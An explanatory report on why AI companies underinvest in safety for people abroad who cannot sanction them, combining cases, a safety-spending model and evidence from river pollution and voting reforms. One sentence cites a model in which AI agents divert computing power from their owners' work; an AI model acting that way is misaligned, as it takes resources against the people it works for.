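# Safety incentives when AI harms fall on people with no political voice over the deployer

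## How AI harms reach people who cannot hold the deployer to account

A small number of companies, many of them American, build AI systems that people use in nearly every country. Anthony, Sharma and Noor report in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that North America received almost 40 percent of the world's AI revenue in 2022, though it had less than 8 percent of the world's population. When one of these systems fails, it can harm people in another country who have no power over the company that built it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the evidence on AI risk, lists such cross-border harms and companies' freedom to move away from strict rules among the reasons AI is difficult to govern.

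Oweke's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* describes cancer-detection algorithms that were trained on patients in high-income countries and misdiagnose patients in the Global South (roughly, the poorer countries) because the training data left out darker skin and local patterns of disease. This can happen without anyone intending it. But a patient in a poorer country has few ways to penalize the company for the error, so the company has less reason to look for it.

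### Developers, deployers and the states that govern them

A developer builds an AI system and a deployer puts it to use. They may be the same company, or separate companies in different countries. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a firm in Southeast Asia, the deployer, that builds a medical chatbot on a Llama model developed by Meta. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the local firm's liability is fairly clear, but Meta's is unsettled.

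European law divides the roles in nearly the same way. The EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, calls a company that develops a system and markets it under its own name a "provider", and a body that uses the system under its own authority a "deployer". The Act's term "placing on the market" refers only to the Union's market, which matters a good deal for exports.

The home state governs the company, and the host state is where people use the system and the harm occurs. For a French supermarket chain with shops in Senegal, France is the home state and Senegal the host. A Senegalese shopper who falls ill from the chain's food can go to a Senegalese inspector but has no vote, lobby or regulator in France, and so is a non-constituent there. The non-constituents of an AI system are the people it affects who have no vote, lobby or regulator in the country that governs its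 developer or deployer. Most, but not all, live abroad. Oweke mentions asylum seekers in Europe, where border authorities use AI to check identities and judge whether a story is credible. A mistake may send someone back to persecution, and that person cannot vote in the country that made it.

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no part in the decision to carry it out. A bar that plays loud music until three in the morning keeps its neighbours awake, but their lost sleep doesn't reduce its profits. If the council fines the bar for every noisy night, the owner has to internalise the cost, which means considering the neighbours' sleep when deciding whether to pay for soundproofing. The council has a reason to impose the fine because the neighbours elect it. If the noise reached only the next town, whose residents elect a different council, the owner might never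 face any pressure to reduce it.

International law does little to close that gap. According to the commentary on the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, reproduced in Shift's *Pillar 1*, human rights law does not generally require home states to regulate what their companies do abroad. It does not generally forbid them to either, provided they have a recognised basis for jurisdiction. Some campaigners argue that home states already have a duty to regulate, but *The home state duty to regulate TNCS abroad*, a Danish Institute for Human Rights paper on transnational corporations, disputes this. Either way, a home state may usually protect foreigners from its own companies if it wants to, but its voters seldom ask it to.

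In the United States, the official method for judging regulations has much the same bias. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide, tells agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of a new rule. The 2003 version required them to focus on effects that "accrue to citizens and residents of the United States" and to report effects abroad separately. A 2023 draft widened the analysis to include noncitizens living abroad (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023). The revised circular, dated November 2023, lasted little more than a year. An executive order of 31 January 2025 directed the budget office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies may still report foreigners' losses separately, but a safety rule that costs American firms one dollar and saves people abroad ten counts as a loss in the main analysis.

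### What happens to the usual remedies at a border

Within one country, people who fear a company's product can sue, stop buying, complain publicly, or vote for politicians who will regulate it. These options all weaken when the victim lives abroad, some more than others. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, the political scientists Grant and Keohane (2005) list seven mechanisms that hold the powerful to account across borders, and elections are not among them. The mechanisms they consider relevant to firms are market and reputational pressure, and they judge this pressure to be stronger on media firms and consumer brands than on lesser-known companies.

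People harmed abroad have no vote over the company's own regulator. They can vote only for a host government, which could regulate the product locally but has reasons to hesitate. Anthony and colleagues describe the worry that a protective rule will drive away investment the country badly needs. Even if one country does act, the company can sell in a more permissive one. Arun (2024), in *Transnational AI and Corporate Imperialism*, compares this with how companies export pesticides from the United States that farmers there may not use. Some of the pesticide comes back on imported food, which gives Americans a selfish reason to care. Arun expects the effects of harmful AI to come back too, through refugees and crime, among other things. That may be true, but the route is much less direct than it is for pesticides, so a legislature can ignore it more easily.

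People can sue a deployer in another country, but it is harder than suing one at home. Tran recounts the case of a regional mayor in Australia who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated the mayor in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead, but it raised questions about which country's courts could hear it, which country's law applied, and whether a company is responsible for what its chatbot makes up. The mayor was an elected official in a rich English-speaking country with well-functioning courts. A farmer without these advantages who gets a wrong diagnosis from a chatbot would find it much harder to sue.

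Only a company's customers can put pressure on it by refusing to buy, and their leverage is roughly proportional to what they spend. If a country supplies one percent of a company's revenue, a total boycott there threatens only that one percent.

Users outside a company's home country can complain about AI harms, but their complaints may not reach the relevant staff. Anthony and colleagues point out that multinational companies tend to keep their policy and responsible-AI teams at headquarters, often in the United States, and to staff regional offices for sales and operations. A user in the Global South who reports an algorithmic harm therefore reaches someone whose job has little to do with it. Arun cites an account in the Indian press that Microsoft tested its Bing chatbot "Sydney" in India first, and apparently ignored Indian users' reports of disturbing conversations until the columnist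 Kevin Roose described one in the *New York Times*. This is a single case, and Arun hedges it. If the account is right, Microsoft's response depended on who complained, since the complaints were much the same.

### Three cases

Social media platforms remove posts that threaten people or incite violence, and AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Both protections depend on data and reviewers in each language, so they tend to be weak in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data for training and testing AI, however many people speak them. The people harmed are often users who earn the company little. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* describes slow or inadequate responses to appeals, especially in markets without the leverage to demand better. Meta has been replacing human moderators with AI, and its employees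 told the *Guardian* in November 2026 that the new systems misread nuance, particularly outside English, according to Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). Meta replied that its latest systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average. Both claims could be true, because the average can improve while results in languages such as Amharic or Burmese get worse.

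The buyer of exported surveillance technology is a government, often the victim's own. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU AI Act at risk as European Parliament may legitimize abusive technologies* reports that companies in France, Sweden and the Netherlands sold facial recognition and network cameras to key players in China's mass surveillance apparatus, creating a risk that the authorities would use them against Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups. The people under surveillance are not the customers, and the customer may be satisfied with the product because of what it does to them.

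Workers can lose their jobs to an AI system they have never used. Suppose an insurance company in Ohio replaces its call-centre contractor in Manila with an AI system that answers the phones. The call-centre staff neither bought nor used the system, and it works as its makers intended. Economists call the staff's loss a pecuniary externality, meaning one that reaches people through prices and wages. Many would not count it as a safety failure, since the same change makes insurance cheaper to run. Arun traces the outsourcing of mental work from call centres to content moderation and then to labelling data for AI. Hellerstein reported in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (2023) that Sama, a contractor with a large hub in Nairobi, for a time handled most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. This shows how exposed such work is, though not that AI has already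 taken it. The cases can also overlap, since a platform that replaces reviewers with software may affect both the people abroad who did the work and the people who relied on moderation in their own language.

| | Language coverage | Surveillance exports | Displaced work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who buys | Advertisers, or paying users and businesses | A government agency | An employer, often in another country |
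| Who is harmed | Users, and people around them | The people the agency watches | Workers who may never use the system |
| Who governs the company | The home state | The home state | The developer's home state and the employer's state |
| Who governs where the harm occurs | A host state, often with little leverage | The host state, which is itself the buyer | The workers' state, which has no say over the purchase |

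These differences determine which remedies could work. A platform with poor coverage of some language is usually well known, with local users and perhaps a local office. Newspapers can embarrass it, and a host government with a large enough market can threaten it with fines, though this pressure may be weak.

Little of that applies to surveillance. The host government will not fine a company for a sale the government asked for, and a firm that sells cameras to police forces has few consumers to lose. Better engineering may even do harm, because more accurate facial recognition finds more dissidents. The company's home state is best placed to stop the sale, at the point of export, but it may not be trying. According to the digital rights network EDRi, the EU's AI Act lets European companies export systems that it bans inside the Union.

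In the call-centre example there is no clear host state, because the system runs in Ohio and the harm occurs in the Philippines. The workers have no defect to sue over. A boycott would require customers in Ohio to pay more for the sake of strangers. If anyone makes up the workers' losses, it will probably be a government, through taxes, retraining or income support. Neither government is an obvious candidate, however, because the Philippine government has no control over the sale and the injured workers live outside the jurisdiction of the government that does.

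### Voice over the company and voice at home

People who have no say over the foreign governments that regulate a technology company may still have a say over their own. A voter in India has no say over the American agencies that govern Meta or Microsoft, but does have one over the Indian government, which can regulate both companies within India and is large enough that they take it seriously. A Uyghur in Xinjiang has no say over the European states that govern the camera makers, and no effective say over the government that runs the cameras. A remedy that works through the host state might help the Indian voter, but it will not help the Uyghur, and it will do harm if it gives that state more control over the technology. Citizens of small democracies are in an intermediate position because they can vote their government out, but that government has little bargaining power.

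A vote in the deployer's home state does not guarantee protection either. Anthony and colleagues argue that the root cause is power more than geography, and they cite algorithms that the US government used to support healthcare decisions. Racial bias in those algorithms cut the number of Black patients they identified for necessary care by more than half. Most of those patients were constituents in the full legal sense, which suggests that the border does not explain every harm that happens abroad. Still, Americans who learn of such an algorithm can take the matter to a court, an agency or a member of Congress, while a foreigner harmed by the same product would struggle to interest any of them.

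People can be worse off if a company stays away. In rural India, where there is on average fewer than one doctor for every 1,000 patients, Anthony and colleagues think AI support for diagnosis could transform access to basic care. They also cite reports that image-recognition tools for spotting crop pests have saved smallholders in Tanzania $100 million. A company that suddenly faces heavy liability in a small market can make its product safer there or leave, and leaving may well be cheaper. Patients who might have had a flawed diagnosis would then get no diagnosis. Sometimes a country can adapt the technology itself. When Tanzania wanted AI to help decide which roads to repair, the existing algorithms did badly on dirt roads because they had been trained on smooth American and European ones, so the government worked with researchers to label local images and train a new algorithm from scratch.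 That takes money and skilled people, which the places with the worst coverage tend to lack. Someone on a police watch list, by contrast, gains when the supplier leaves, unless a competitor takes its place.

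## A model of safety spending when some victims count for less

Suppose a company sells a chatbot in its home state and in one foreign country. Without safeguards, the chatbot would do $100 million of harm a year in each place, for example by giving bad medical advice or helping fraudsters. The company can spend money to reduce the harm, and how much it spends depends on the share of the harm it expects to pay for. As that share falls, spending falls slowly at first and then faster, and it reaches zero well before the share does.

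### The company's choice

Let s be the company's yearly safety spending on one group of people, and D the harm that group would suffer with no safeguards. The weight w is the share of the harm's cost that the company expects to bear itself, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The last quantity, k, measures how slowly spending reduces harm: every additional k of spending cuts the remaining harm to about 37 percent of what it was. The company picks s to minimise its total cost, which is

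s + wD·exp(−s/k)

This model is a variant of the standard economic model of accidents. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) defines the efficient level of care as the one that minimises the cost of care plus the expected loss from accidents, which is the formula above with w set to 1.

The company goes on spending for as long as the next dollar saves it more than a dollar. At spending s, the next dollar saves it (wD/k)·exp(−s/k). Setting this equal to one and solving for s gives

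s* = k·ln(wD/k)

If wD is at or below k, even the first dollar of safety spending saves the company at most a dollar, so the company spends nothing. Otherwise the remaining harm is k/w, so halving the weight w doubles it.

The result of zero spending does not depend on this curve. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models companies that buy extra safety training for a language model, using a curve from research on how models improve with more data. Those companies also buy nothing if the model is already safe enough for their purposes. A company would always spend something only if the first dollar were enormously effective, which may be true of a few cheap precautions.

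Tsoy also finds that larger markets get more safety investment. This effect is stark in the simple formula, because the remaining harm, k/w, doesn't depend on the potential harm, D. Suppose k is $10 million and two countries both have full weight. One has 100 million people and $100 million of potential harm, and the other has 20 million people and $20 million of potential harm. Both end up with $10 million of harm, so each person in the smaller country bears five times as much. This happens without any bias against the smaller country, because a safeguard costs the same however many people it protects.

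### Separable and shared safeguards

A separable safeguard, such as reviewers for one language, protects only one group, so the company decides on each group's protection separately. A shared safeguard protects everyone at once, as when a developer removes instructions for making poisons from a model's training data. The company makes a single decision about a shared safeguard, adding up what harm to all the groups would cost it.

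The table shows the chatbot company's results in millions of dollars, with k = 10 and D = 100 for each group. It assumes a weight of 1 for home victims, which is generous.

| Foreign weight | Separable: spending on foreigners | Separable: foreign harm | Shared: total spending | Shared: foreign harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 20 | 27 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100 | 24 | 9 |
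| 0 | 0 | 100 | 23 | 10 |

With separable safeguards, a weight of 0.1 has the same result as a weight of zero. The company saves the $23 million it would have spent at full weight, and foreigners suffer an additional $90 million of harm. With shared safeguards, harm to foreigners falls to $10 million even if they have zero weight, because people at home want the protection and the company cannot give it to them alone. If both groups have full weight, the company spends $30 million and harm to each group falls to $5 million, so people at home also benefit when foreigners count.

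Non-constituents therefore suffer most where a company can withhold protection from them. Someone with limited influence over the company may do better to push for a shared safeguard than for a higher weight. Raising the foreign weight from 0.1 to 0.2 would cut foreign harm from 100 to 50, while a shared safeguard would cut it to 9 with no change in the weight.

This only works if people at home face the same danger. A company that builds a camera system only for foreign police has no victims at home, so no one there demands safeguards that would also protect foreigners. Many safeguards also carry over only partly. Safety training in English, for instance, may work to some extent in other languages. If half of the $23 million spent at home is effective abroad, foreign harm falls to about 32 even if the company spends nothing more. At a foreign weight of 0.5, the company would spend about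 $5 million more, cutting the harm to 20. Tsoy uses a similar term for how well a provider's safety training transfers to its customers' uses. When the provider does more, the customers do less, but the total doesn't fall.

Companies also have some choice over whether a safeguard is shared. A filter that checks every message costs money to run, so a company could switch it off in countries where the harm costs it little. It could also launch a product in a new language before testing it in that language.

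If competitors can benefit from a safeguard, the company may underspend on it even at home. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists large upfront costs and spillovers to other firms among the reasons the industry does too little AI safety research. Tsoy finds that a model provider may invest too little because the businesses that use its model don't fully pay it for the benefit. Foreigners who depend on home demand for safety then get a share of spending that was already too low.

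### What the weight is made of

The weight is the chance that a harm triggers a sanction, multiplied by the size of the sanction relative to the harm. A sanction is anything that costs the company money, including damages, fines and lost sales. If one harm in five leads to a sanction, and the sanction equals half the harm, the weight is 0.1. At that weight, the company in the example spends nothing on safety.

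When several channels operate, their contributions add up, so a weak remedy can be worth having if there are others for it to add to. Suppose one harm in fifty leads to a lawsuit that recovers the full loss, which contributes 0.02. Three in ten lead customers to leave, but the lost revenue is only a tenth of the harm, which contributes 0.03. One in ten leads to a fine of half the harm, which contributes 0.05. The total is again 0.1, and the company again spends nothing. Adding a fourth channel that contributed 0.1 would bring the weight to 0.2 and halve the harm. Without the other three, the fourth channel would not lead the company to spend anything either.

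*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains the same fraction, called the deployer's "skin in the game". It falls toward zero when liability is weak, enforcement is lax, or harm is diffuse and delayed. Harm to non-constituents often meets all these conditions, for the same reasons that it is hard to sue, complain or vote across a border.

The remedy depends on which of the two factors is low. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) separates victims' reluctance to sue from the injurer's insolvency, which legal scholars used to treat as much the same problem. Courts can in principle make up for a low chance of being sued with larger awards. If one victim in five sues, damages of five times the loss bring the weight back to 1. Larger awards don't work on a company that lacks the money to pay them.

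### Fixed costs and companies that cannot pay

The formula assumes that a company can buy safety a dollar at a time. But to protect speakers of a new language, it may first have to hire people who read that language and build a set of test questions. Suppose this costs $30 million before any harm is prevented. At full weight, the company still goes ahead, because its total cost is 63 (30 to start, 23 in further spending, and 10 for the remaining harm), compared with 100 if it does nothing. At a weight of 0.5, going ahead costs it 56 and doing nothing costs it 50, so it does nothing, and foreign harm stays at 100 instead of falling to 20.

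This fixed cost raises the cutoff weight, below which the company spends nothing, from 0.1 to just under 0.6. A modest fall in the weight can thus remove a language's protection entirely. The same arithmetic suggests that someone else could remedy this, without any sanction, by paying the fixed cost. The Tanzanian government did something like this for its road-repair algorithm.

A company's assets also limit the weight. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 causes $100,000 of damage. Because the injurer can lose only $30,000, it treats the liability as $30,000, so the weight is at most 0.3 even if every victim sues and wins. Lawyers call such an injurer judgment-proof. In the chatbot example, a weight of 0.3 means spending of 11 and remaining harm of 33. Shavell proves that under strict liability, where the injurer pays for any accident it causes, an injurer with few enough assets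 takes no care.

The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where an injurer who took proper care pays nothing. If proper care means spending $23 million, the chatbot company avoids liability by spending that amount, which is its cheapest option at any weight above about 0.37. At a weight of 0.5, it would spend $23 million under negligence but only $16 million under strict liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan question whether negligence has this advantage in most cases. The advantage also depends on a court being willing to decide how much care the company owes people abroad.

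The largest AI companies are hard to bankrupt. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, asked which firms could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and whether OpenAI could survive depended on whether its investors would put in more money.

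The bankruptcy of Character.AI, whose chatbots play companions and fictional characters, shows how little money may be left to pay victims. Families sued the company, alleging that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The winning bidder offered $24.7 million in cash for the app and the continuing business, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays a report that the company was also losing $8 to $9 million a month as of August.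 Families who win their lawsuits may have to share what remains with other creditors, and a claimant abroad would have to seek a share through a Delaware court.

In poorer countries, the company that deals directly with the victims may be much smaller still. The Southeast Asian firm with the medical chatbot may have almost no assets. Tsoy assumes that only such downstream firms bear the cost of accidents, because it is hard to hold the model's provider responsible for what others do with it. The provider then has a reason to care about safety only because its customers will pay more for a safer model. A large company can also operate abroad through a subsidiary with few assets.

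The remedies Shavell considers include making a parent company liable for its subsidiary, regulating safety measures directly, and requiring companies to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that asset requirements may shut out firms that ought to be operating, and that compulsory insurance improves care only if the insurer can observe how much care a firm takes. An insurer in London may find it hard to tell how carefully a company has tested its chatbot in Amharic. If the insurer can't tell, the company will pay the same premium however carefully it tests, so it has even less reason to test.

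### Bargaining with the company, or taxing it

In the separable case with a weight of 0.1, the company declines to spend $23 million on safeguards that would spare people abroad $90 million of harm. Both sides would gain if those people paid the company, say, $40 million to install the safeguards. Coase (1960) argues in *The Problem of Social Cost* that such deals would always happen if bargaining cost nothing.

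The argument uses a cattle-raiser whose animals trample a neighbouring farmer's crops. A third steer destroys $3 of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, keeping that steer costs $3 in damages. If not, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have it removed, and keeping it means turning down that money. Because the steer costs the cattle-raiser $3 either way, liability law determines who pays whom but doesn't change the size of the herd.

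Coase recognised that real bargaining takes work. People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. The farmer has one neighbour and can count the steers, but the chatbot's victims may number in the millions and don't know in advance that they will be victims. Each would prefer that the others paid. If they did raise the money, they would have trouble checking how the company spent it and might have no court to enforce the contract. Poor people may also be unable to pay what their own safety is worth to them. A host government can avoid some of these difficulties by bargaining for everyone at once, but not if it is itself the customer, as it may be with the surveillance cameras.

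Coase also argues that harm is reciprocal, since protecting the farmer's crops means less beef for the cattle-raiser. Rules that make a chatbot safer may likewise make it less useful to some people. He therefore cautions that regulation has costs of its own and may be worse than doing nothing. But he grants that regulation is most likely to help when a great many people are affected, as with smoke, and most non-constituents belong to a group that large.

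The older solution is a tax. Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, describes "uncharged disservices" to people outside a transaction, such as factory smoke that dirties a whole town's washing. The buyer and seller can't fix this by rewriting their contract, because the injured people aren't party to it, but the state can tax the activity. In the chatbot model, the right tax is the share of the harm that the company doesn't already bear. At a weight of 0.1, the tax is 90 cents per dollar of remaining foreign harm, and the company then spends the full 23.

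To set such a tax, the state has to measure harm in each country and language, which is difficult when victims' complaints don't reach anyone. A flat tax on something visible, such as the number of users, would be easier to set, but the company would owe the same amount whether or not it protected those users. The tax would therefore give it no reason to spend more on safety and some reason to leave. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, finds a related problem in a model where AI agents divert computing power from their owners' work, which raises a risk that everyone shares. In a two-sector example, a small charge on AI capacity in one sector raises welfare, while a charge on the other sector lowers it, because each charge also shifts investment and prices elsewhere.

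Even a well-designed tax can drive a company out of a market. Suppose the foreign market earns the chatbot company $20 million a year before safety costs, and its users get another $50 million of benefit beyond what they pay. At a weight of 0.1, the company stays, spends nothing on safety and does $100 million of harm, for a net loss of $30 million. With the tax, safety spending and remaining harm would together cost the company $33 million, so it leaves and the net benefit is zero. That is better, but the best outcome is a safe chatbot that stays, which would be worth $37 million. The company would need a subsidy of at least $13 million to stay. Tsoy also finds that fines raise safety investment but cut profits, while subsidies raise both but need public money.

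It is also unclear which government would impose the tax. A host state can do so only if the company values its market enough to stay. The home state has the power but may not use it, because it may not count harm abroad. Pigou himself measures gains and losses by the "national dividend", roughly the country's income. If a loan lets a foreign government fight a war it could not otherwise have afforded, he would subtract the war's cost to the English from the lenders' interest, but makes no deduction for the people it kills abroad. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 similarly focuses on domestic costs and benefits.

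### What the model leaves out

The company in the model cares only about money, but people at real companies often care about more. An engineer may fix a fault that harms people in Myanmar because it seems wrong to leave it. One way to include this concern is to add a moral weight to the financial one. If the financial weight is zero and the moral weight is 0.2, the company spends 7 and the harm halves. The moral weight is hard to measure in practice, and it may shrink when budgets are tight.

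The company also has to guess how much harm it is doing. If few complaints arrive from a country, the company may believe that D is 10 when it is really 100. It will then spend nothing, even if it gives those people full weight. An outsider would see the same neglect as with a low weight, but in this case better reporting would help and heavier fines might not.

Unequal results don't prove unequal weights, either. If safety is three times as expensive in a language with little training data, so that k is 30 there, a company that counts everyone fully will spend more on that language ($36 million) and still leave three times the harm. A weight of one third with k at 10 would leave the same harm. Researchers who study pollution near borders face this difficulty too, so they look for similar polluters that differ mainly in who lives downwind or downstream. The model isn't useful for a pecuniary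 externality such as lost call-centre work, since no safeguard would prevent it.

Finally, safeguards in the model only protect people, but some real ones also censor people or shut them out. A chatbot that refuses all medical questions might suit Americans who can see a doctor. Suppose the rule cuts the harm in a country with few doctors from 20 to 2, but also takes away answers worth 25 to people there. They would be better off without the rule, but they get it anyway because the safeguard is shared. The cheapest way to prevent harm in a small market may be to block its users altogether, and those users would then count as perfectly safe in the model.

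## Evidence from pollution and from extending the vote

Little data exists on how much harm AI systems do in each country, which makes it hard to check directly whether people with no political voice over the deployer get less protection. Economists have tested the same idea on governments, for which they have decades of measurements. Rivers are useful for this because water flows one way. A factory at the upstream end of a county pollutes the rest of the county, while one at the downstream end mostly pollutes neighbouring counties, whose residents vote for different officials.

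### Rivers that cross borders

Sigman (2001), in *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers*, compared international rivers with domestic ones, using readings from a UN monitoring network. The results suggested that free riding, where countries leave their pollution for a neighbour to suffer, may substantially increase pollution in international rivers. But the estimates depended on whether Sigman allowed for differences between countries. A country with many shared rivers may have dirty water for reasons unrelated to its borders, such as being too poor to treat its sewage.

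The European Union may be a special case, since its members share environmental laws and a court. In *Trade and Pollution in Shared Resources*, Sigman (2002) tested whether countries that trade more keep their shared rivers cleaner, analyzing EU and non-EU rivers separately. Outside the EU, twice as much trade was associated with about 10 percent less pollution at stations downstream of a border. Inside the EU, more trade was not associated with less pollution, perhaps because members had other ways to settle disputes. The sample was small, with 73 stations.

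Governments also choose what to report. Sigman points out that upstream countries have an incentive to report their cleaner water, and downstream countries their dirtier water. Even rich countries' data have this kind of problem. Beck, Bernauer and Kalbhenn (2009) found that in the European Environment Agency's monitoring network from 1965 to 2005, countries reported less monitoring in river basins under more environmental pressure. Dams are harder to hide, and *Damming the Commons* (Olmstead and Sigman, 2015) found that major dams are more common in areas some distance upstream of a foreign country, which also suggests that governments discount costs to foreigners.

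A better test would keep the river and the people the same and move only the border. Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, found such a test in Brazil, where the number of counties grew from 4,492 in 1991 to 5,807 in 2005 as existing counties split. After a split, some people downstream can no longer vote for the upstream mayor, though they haven't moved. Lipscomb and Mobarak used 5,989 readings of biochemical oxygen demand from 372 pairs of monitoring stations between 1990 and 2007. This measure is high when water contains a lot of organic waste, such as sewage.

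Pollution rose by about 2.1 percent for each kilometre closer to the point where the river left the county, and it rose faster near the border. Each additional border the river crossed added about 3 percent. Satellite images of lights at night suggest this happened because counties let more settlements grow beside the river in their downstream parts, probably without adequate sewers.

The main threat to this result is that counties don't split at random. A fast-growing district might both break away and produce more sewage. Lipscomb and Mobarak therefore also compared large border shifts with small ones among the counties that did split, and checked that the pattern was absent in the years before the splits. Their study is fairly strong evidence that the weight w matters, because moving the border changes little besides whose losses the mayor has to care about.

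The effect is much smaller than in the chatbot example, where harm rises tenfold if the weight falls from 1 to 0. One reason may be that Brazilian counties have to follow state and federal pollution rules, which still protect people across a county border. An AI company may face no such rules abroad, so the effect could be larger. Lipscomb and Mobarak also cite Sigman (2005), who found that when US states took over water regulation from the federal government, water quality downstream of those states worsened by about 4 percent.

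River pollution is an imperfect guide to AI harm. It weakens as it travels, so a county can spare its own residents by putting a factory near where the river leaves the county, but a chatbot's bad medical advice is just as harmful far from the company's headquarters. The AI equivalent of the downstream county is a language or market where the company can cut protection without cutting it elsewhere. Companies also have different incentives from mayors. A mayor needs votes from poor residents and gets none from rich foreigners, while a company may care much more about a rich foreign customer than about a poor person at home. The border studies are therefore better evidence about AI regulators than about AI companies.

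### Chinese provinces with pollution targets

In 2001 China's central government set a target of cutting pollutant discharges by 10 percent by the end of 2005. It gave every province its own target and evaluated officials partly on whether they met it. Provinces could decide where to enforce the rules.

Cai, Chen and Gong (2016), in *Polluting thy neighbor*, studied 232 counties near provincial borders along 24 major rivers from 2001 to 2008. They compared the output of water-polluting industries, relative to cleaner industries, in the last county before a border and the first county after it. Because the upstream province might suit dirty industries for other reasons, such as having more raw materials, they subtracted the same difference for neighbouring counties away from the river. After this adjustment, water-polluting industries produced about 20 percent more in the last riverside county.

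Cai and colleagues found no such effect among counties in the middle of a province, and a much weaker one before 2001. Water-polluting firms in the last county also paid 11.5 percent less in pollution fees than those in interior counties, after adjusting for their size and output, which suggests officials there were more lenient. But the study measures industrial output, not water quality, and polluting firms might have favoured those riverbanks for reasons the data don't capture. Enforcement doesn't always weaken at a border. Cai and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Konisky and Woods that found more inspections of polluting facilities in American counties along state borders than in the interior.

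The extra pollution came mainly from private Chinese firms. Foreign firms showed no such effect, and Cai and colleagues suggest this may be because they often face stricter environmental rules in their home countries. If so, regulation in a firm's home country can protect people abroad even when local authorities are lenient. But foreign firms had fewer connections to Chinese officials, so they may instead have been less able to benefit from the leniency.

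If a regulator set a single target for a chatbot's overall rate of harmful answers, the company could choose which people to protect, as the provinces could.

The Chinese government changed the incentives in 2006, giving provincial leaders better prospects of promotion if they reduced chemical oxygen demand, another measure of organic pollution, at monitoring stations, including those on provincial borders. Kahn, Li and Zhao (2013), in *Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders*, compared how border stations and other stations changed after the reform. The American Economic Association's *Why does water pollution get worse at political boundaries* (2015) summarises the results from 499 stations. Before the reform, average chemical oxygen demand at border stations was 12.6 milligrams per litre, about 70 percent higher than in the interior. By 2010 it had fallen by about 2 milligrams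 per litre more than elsewhere, closing just over a third of the gap. The response was much greater in provinces with young governors, who had longer careers ahead of them.

Petroleum, mercury and phenol are more harmful to health, but they didn't count towards promotion, and their levels didn't fall significantly at the borders. This makes it less likely that border areas were getting cleaner for some unrelated reason. It also shows that officials responded narrowly to what counted towards promotion. Similarly, He, Wang and Zhang found that officials were stricter with polluters just upstream of a monitoring station, whose waste affected the reading, than with those just downstream. The gap appeared only after the central government linked readings to promotions.

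These officials were trying to please a superior, so they resemble company managers more than elected mayors do. If a company tied its managers' bonuses to safety tests in ten languages, the managers would probably improve safety in those languages, but they might do nothing for other languages or about harms the tests didn't cover.

### Extending the vote

The opposite test is to give political power to people who lacked it and see whether they get more protection. American women gained the vote at different times in different states, and 29 of the 48 states had granted it in some form before a constitutional amendment extended it nationwide in 1920. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, Miller (2008) used these differences in timing and found that child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent after women gained the vote, or about 20,000 fewer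 child deaths a year nationwide.

Local governments suddenly spent much more on public health, including door-to-door campaigns to teach hygiene. Deaths fell only for infectious diseases that hygiene could help prevent, which fits this explanation. States that gave women the vote may already have been improving in other ways, but *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (Miller 2006), an early draft, reports no unusual change in child mortality just before the laws took effect. The effects were also similar in states that chose women's suffrage and in states that had to accept it under the amendment.

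A credible threat to vote against politicians can protect people even if they never carry it out. Politicians responded to women's suffrage before they knew how women would vote. In 1921, Congress passed the Sheppard-Towner Act, which provided more than a million dollars a year for child health. Miller quotes a historian who thought Congress acted mainly out of "fear of being punished at the polls".

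The children who survived couldn't vote, but their mothers could. People abroad might likewise benefit if enough voters in the home state care about them, for instance because of relatives there. But such voters are a much smaller share of the electorate than American women were, and they may not hear about the harm.

In Brazil, many less educated people could vote in principle, but errors on their paper ballots kept their votes from counting. Electronic voting machines with visual aids made voting easier. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara, 2015) compared municipalities on either side of the cutoff for receiving the machines in the 1998 election. The full sample had 5,281 municipalities (Ribeiro, 2022, *What are the benefits of electronic voting in Brazilian states*). An earlier version of the paper (Fujiwara, 2010) estimated that the machines in effect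 gave the vote to 11 percent of the electorate.

State governments then shifted spending toward health care, which especially helps the poor. Health spending rose by a third, according to the headline of Oxfam's *How introducing electronic votes in Brazil saved lives* (2017). Less educated mothers made more prenatal visits and had fewer underweight babies, while more educated mothers saw no such gains.

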